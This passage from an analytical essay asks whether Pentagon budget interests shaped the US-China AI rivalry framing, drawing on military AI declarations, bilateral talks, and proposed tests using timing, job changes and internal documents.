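Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge researcher, blames the rivalry framing on people who profit from it. His paper *The Most Dangerous Fiction*, in a passage reproduced in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025), argues that the contest for global dominance "began as, and in significant regards remains to date, a fiction". He says that people in the West promote it far more than people in China do, and that many of them stand to gain from investments or looser rules. In his view, the real race to AGI is among American companies. He calls the fiction dangerous partly because governments that believe it may make it true. His explanation is close to the claim about budgets, but the interests he describes are mainly commercial,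 and showing that someone benefits from an idea does not show that the benefit produced it.

Khlaaf and Myers West (2025), in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, argue that AI companies and AI safety organizations have used talk of an arms race to speed military adoption of models that would fail traditional safety tests. They note that Chauncey Starr, a nuclear engineer who had worked on the atomic bomb, developed ways to set limits on acceptable risk during the arms race with the Soviet Union, so rivalry does not force a country to lower its standards. They hold technologists responsible and treat established military safety standards as worth defending, which fits the explanation about companies better than the one about Pentagon budgets.

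### Declarations and talks

Defense officials did not resist the diplomacy of 2023 and 2024, at least in public. If their budgets had made them hostile to every joint limit, we would expect them to have resisted it.

The State Department launched the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in The Hague in February 2023. Governments that endorse it promise to use military AI lawfully, test it, have senior officials oversee the riskiest uses, and keep the ability to switch off systems that behave in unintended ways. The promises are not legally binding. Defense officials supplied much of the substance, since several promises closely follow the Pentagon's 2020 ethical principles and its directive on autonomous weapons. They also took part in the first meeting of endorsing countries, in Maryland in March 2024. More than 50 governments have endorsed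 the declaration, but China and Russia have not. The first version included a commitment to human control over nuclear weapons decisions, which the final text of November 2023 left out.

That same month, Biden and Xi agreed that their governments would talk about AI. Officials met in Geneva on May 14, 2024. The White House and the State Department, not the Pentagon, led the American delegation. Transformer lists Tarun Chhabra, one of the delegation's two heads, among the people behind the 2022 controls on chip exports to China. An official could evidently try to slow China's AI and still want to discuss the dangers of AI. The Americans complained about China's misuse of AI, the Chinese complained about American restrictions, and the meeting produced no agreement.

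Biden and Xi went further in Lima on November 16, 2024, when they affirmed that people should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. The White House handled the diplomacy, and the Pentagon's main contribution was the nuclear policy review it wrote two years earlier, which committed the United States to human control. Rendall and colleagues doubt that all nuclear powers would follow such a rule, and think automation might appeal to weaker states that are falling behind. They cite the Soviet "dead hand", a system for automating a launch, as a precedent.

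These cases disprove a crude version of the claim, that an office that benefits from rivalry will oppose any agreement. They are a weak test of a more careful version, because they required the Pentagon to change almost nothing. American forces had already adopted most of the practices in the declaration and kept people in charge of nuclear weapons. Nobody asked defense officials to accept a limit that would significantly restrict their AI programs, such as a cap on the size of the models they could train or buy.

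Later efforts have had even less to do with the Pentagon. According to Transformer, the Wall Street Journal reported in 2026 that the two governments were considering official talks on AI led by Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. In a June working paper, the historian Ferguson (2026) saw little sign of an arms control agreement. In *A Costly Illusion of Control*, published in The Cairo Review, Paul Triolo blames America's aggressive approach to China for disrupting progress toward shared safety rules. Sacks heard a similar complaint in Shanghai in 2025, when a Chinese participant at a meeting said the first line of Trump's plan had made it very hard for people in China to argue for safety guardrails.

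### How to tell whether the stake mattered

An office can have a stake in the rivalry framing without having done anything to create it. Four kinds of evidence could help show whether an office helped create the framing or only had a stake in it.

| Evidence | If the stake shaped the framing | If it only accompanied the framing |
|---|---|---|
| Timing | An office starts buying frontier AI, and its officials then call it a race before their superiors do | Officials change their language after a new president or secretary does |
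| Offices with different mandates | Offices with military AI budgets use the framing much more than civilian ones under the same president | Both kinds of office change together |
| Officials who change jobs | They soften their views once they no longer need the money | They keep their views |
| Internal papers | Staff add China to a draft to help it win funding | Superiors tell them to add it, or they make the same case when no money is involved |

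Part of the timeline is public, and for frontier AI it mostly counts against the claim. CDAO began working on frontier models in 2023 under a director who rejected the arms race metaphor, and it adopted the language of dominance only after the administration changed. The Pentagon's decision to name China in 2019 is evidence for the claim, but officials were then talking about much narrower AI. Researchers could test the claim more thoroughly by applying Guo and Zhang's method to the budget justifications the Pentagon publishes every year.

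Biden wanted the AI Safety Institute to test models for dangers to the public. In June 2025 the Commerce Department renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and told it to assess adversaries' AI systems and the state of international competition. The office had no military budget, yet it moved toward the rivalry framing at the same time as the Pentagon, which suggests that both were following the White House. But the institute's staff may have accepted the change partly to protect their jobs. In that case, the budget pressure described in the claim would be real but would affect the whole government.

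Officials who changed jobs provide a little more evidence. Jack Shanahan avoided the phrase "arms race" while he ran the Joint AI Center, when using it might have helped him get funding, and he joined unofficial talks with Chinese experts after he retired. Robert Work kept warning about China after he left the Pentagon, but his later posts at a data company and on the commission gave him some stake in the rivalry framing. A proper study would compare what every senior AI official said before, during and after the job, and look especially for people who moved to work unrelated to defense or AI.

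Internal papers would be the most direct evidence, but almost none are public. The lawsuits over Anthropic made a few public, including Emil Michael's emails and his memo on the company. In them, officials argue about who controls a model and don't discuss how to win money by mentioning China. Drafts of budget requests would be more useful, particularly with the comptroller's comments. Many are classified, and the Freedom of Information Act lets agencies withhold internal deliberations for 25 years. The drafts behind the Joint AI Center's first requests, written in 2018, will lose that protection in 2043.
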